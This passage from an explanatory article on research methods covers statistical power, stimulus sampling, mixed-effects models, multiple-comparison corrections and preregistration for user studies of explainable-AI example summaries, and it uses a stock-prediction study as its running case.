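| 15 points | 32 | 44 | 25 |

The stock-prediction study had about 50 people per group. With a correlation of 0.125, it had only a 42 per cent chance of detecting a true nine-point difference. The observed difference would have had to be at least ten points to be significant, so a study this small can detect a true nine-point advantage only by overestimating it.

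Asking 12 questions instead of four would reduce the number of people needed per group from 132 to 76. Further questions would help less and less. At that correlation, each group would still need 48 people even with unlimited questions, because extra questions measure the same people more precisely but do not make them more representative.

Fewer people might be needed to detect the benefit of a summary over no summary. With four questions each, 39 people per group would be enough if students scored 50 per cent without a summary and 68 per cent with one. If Eini Porat and colleagues had divided their 103 students among INSIGHTS, ProtoDash and no summary, they would have had about a 74 per cent chance of detecting that 18-point gain. This would have reduced their chance of detecting a difference between INSIGHTS and ProtoDash, which was already below 50 per cent.

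The hardest part of such a calculation is choosing the size of difference to look for, and earlier results can be a poor guide. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a framework for testing explanations with people, used the accuracy results from its own experiment to calculate how many participants a comparison of six conditions would need. The answer was 154 for a dataset about loans and 22,395 for another dataset, RCDV. *OpenHEXAI* attributes the larger number to noisier results, but it could also mean that the conditions hardly differed on that dataset, in which case it would be a waste to recruit 22,395 people to detect a trivial difference.

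Researchers can better choose a sample size by starting from the smallest difference that would change someone's decision. A hospital might not care whether staff answer 68 or 70 per cent of questions correctly, but might switch to a new kind of summary for a gain of ten percentage points. A study with enough people to detect a ten-point gain would be useful even if it found no significant difference, as long as its confidence interval ruled out a gain that large.

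Few researchers in this field report a power analysis. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies and found that 88 per cent gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. Papers that justified their sample sizes tended to have larger samples. The main text of the stock-prediction paper does not explain why the study had 103 participants.

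### Questions are a sample too

Researchers want to know whether a summary helps people recognise a model's forecasts in general, not just on four charts. The questions are therefore a sample from all those they could have asked. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert H. Clark criticised researchers for overlooking this in experiments on language, and called the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

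Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary brain-imaging study. A brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The researchers would like to conclude that it responds more to nouns than to verbs, but other nouns and verbs might give a different result. An analysis that ignores this variation between words can produce far too many false positives. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate could be at least ten times the intended one, so a test with an intended rate of 5 per cent would give false positives at least half the time.

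Both groups in the stock-prediction study appear to have answered the same four questions, so differences in difficulty between questions do not bias the comparison. But the estimate is less certain if the advantage of INSIGHTS varies from one question to another. Suppose that the advantage averages nine points over all possible questions, with a standard deviation of eight. Using only four questions then contributes a standard error of 8/√4, or four points. Testing a limited number of students contributes 5.1 points, and the combined standard error is 6.5 points. Testing ten times as many students would reduce the error from students to 1.6 points but leave the error from questions at four. Using 40 questions would reduce the error from questions to 1.3 points.

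Ignoring variation between questions is therefore most misleading when a study has many people and few questions. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderately varied stimuli, allowing for that variation reduced the apparent strength of an effect by 17 per cent when 16 people saw 64 stimuli, and by 67 per cent when 64 people saw 16. Those figures come from simulated brain scans, so they cannot be used to estimate how much the stock-prediction result would shrink, but a study with 103 people and four questions has the same imbalance in an extreme form.

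A mixed-effects model can account for differences between people and between questions at once. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends such models for this purpose. For the stock-prediction study, one could be

log odds of a correct answer = a + cT + uᵢ + vⱼ + wⱼT.

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. T is 1 for the INSIGHTS group and 0 for the ProtoDash group, so c is the average advantage of INSIGHTS. The term uᵢ is how much better or worse student i is than average, vⱼ is how easy question j is, and wⱼ is any extra advantage that INSIGHTS has on that question. The model treats the students and questions as samples, and estimates how much u, v and w vary. The more w varies, the less certain the estimate of c is.

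INSIGHTS might seem to help more on hard questions simply because people have less room to improve on questions they already do well on. Suppose that a is 0.75 and c is 0.45, which roughly match the overall scores, and that INSIGHTS has no extra advantage beyond c on any question. For an average student, the formula then gives a score of 79 per cent with ProtoDash and 86 with INSIGHTS on a fairly easy question (v = 0.6), a gain of seven points. On a hard question (v = −0.6), the scores are 54 and 65, a gain of 11 points. A larger gain on a hard question therefore need not mean that INSIGHTS gave people a deeper understanding.

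Four questions are too few to estimate how much the advantage varies from question to question, whichever statistical model is used. With about 50 students per group, the difference between groups on a single question has a standard error of eight or nine points. A study could therefore easily find almost no advantage on two questions and a large one on the other two, even if the true advantage were nine points on all four.

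*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) warns that a small set of questions may also fail to measure what the researchers intended. With 40 questions, researchers could vary the noise, the share and the wrong answers, so that no single visual clue, such as jitter, would be enough to answer them.

Each participant could answer a different random selection of eight or 12 questions rather than 40. Westfall and colleagues point out that the ordinary analysis becomes correct if every person sees a completely different set of stimuli. Spreading the questions out can also save effort. In *How Many Participants?*, Miller (2023) simulated reaction-time experiments with a fixed total number of trials and found that testing many people with a few trials each usually gave more power than testing a few people with many trials each.

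Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people responding to 40 stimuli. Each group in the stock-prediction study gave about 200 answers. Studies of explanations should also count both people and stimuli, but they should not treat 1,600 as a rule, because the differences may be larger and each answer takes longer.

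### Several tests in one study

The stock-prediction questionnaire produced two significant results, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, but when a study tests several questions, some low p-values are likely by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Even with only these two tests, the threshold would have been 0.025, and neither result would have met it.

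That correction can be too strict when people answer related questions in much the same way. Averaging those answers into one score and testing it once avoids the problem. Van der Waa and colleagues did this with their eight questions about how well people felt they understood the system. A question about how demanding the task was should stay separate because it measures something else.

Adding control groups also increases the number of pairs to compare, from three pairs with three groups to six with four. Shymanski and colleagues used Tukey's test, which limits the chance of any false positive across all the pairs to 5 per cent. With this correction, the difference in average error between useful explanations and none had a p-value of 0.07. Without it, the p-value would have been about 0.03, so the correction determined whether the result counted as significant. Researchers who care about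 only one or two comparisons can choose those in advance and correct only for them.

A significant result in one subgroup and not in another does not mean that the effect differs between them. Suppose INSIGHTS adds 14 points for graduate students and four for undergraduates, each with a standard error of seven. Only the graduate students' gain is significant (p = 0.046, compared with p = 0.57 for undergraduates). But the difference between the two gains is ten points with a standard error of 9.9, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

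To find out whether graduates benefit more than undergraduates, researchers must compare the two groups' gains directly. With equal numbers in each group, detecting a nine-point difference between their gains would take roughly 530 people per summary, about four times the 132 needed to detect a nine-point gain overall. Researchers who can't recruit that many can still report the subgroup scores, as long as they present any difference as an idea to test in a later study.

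### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a study of example summaries, the plan should state the main measure, the main comparison, the number of people and questions, and the ranking of questions by difficulty. It should also give the exclusion rules, the exact statistical model and any subgroups the researchers will compare.

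An experiment in another field shows how detailed an analysis plan can be. *Perceptual effects of Arabic grammatical gender on occupational expectations* specified in advance which mixed-effects models the researchers would use for each kind of outcome, how those models would account for differences between participants and between job titles, and which interactions the researchers would explore.

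The plan should also state when recruitment will stop. If researchers check the p-value after each of five equal batches of participants and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05, they have about a 14 per cent chance of finding a difference when none exists. To allow early stopping, they can plan the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one.
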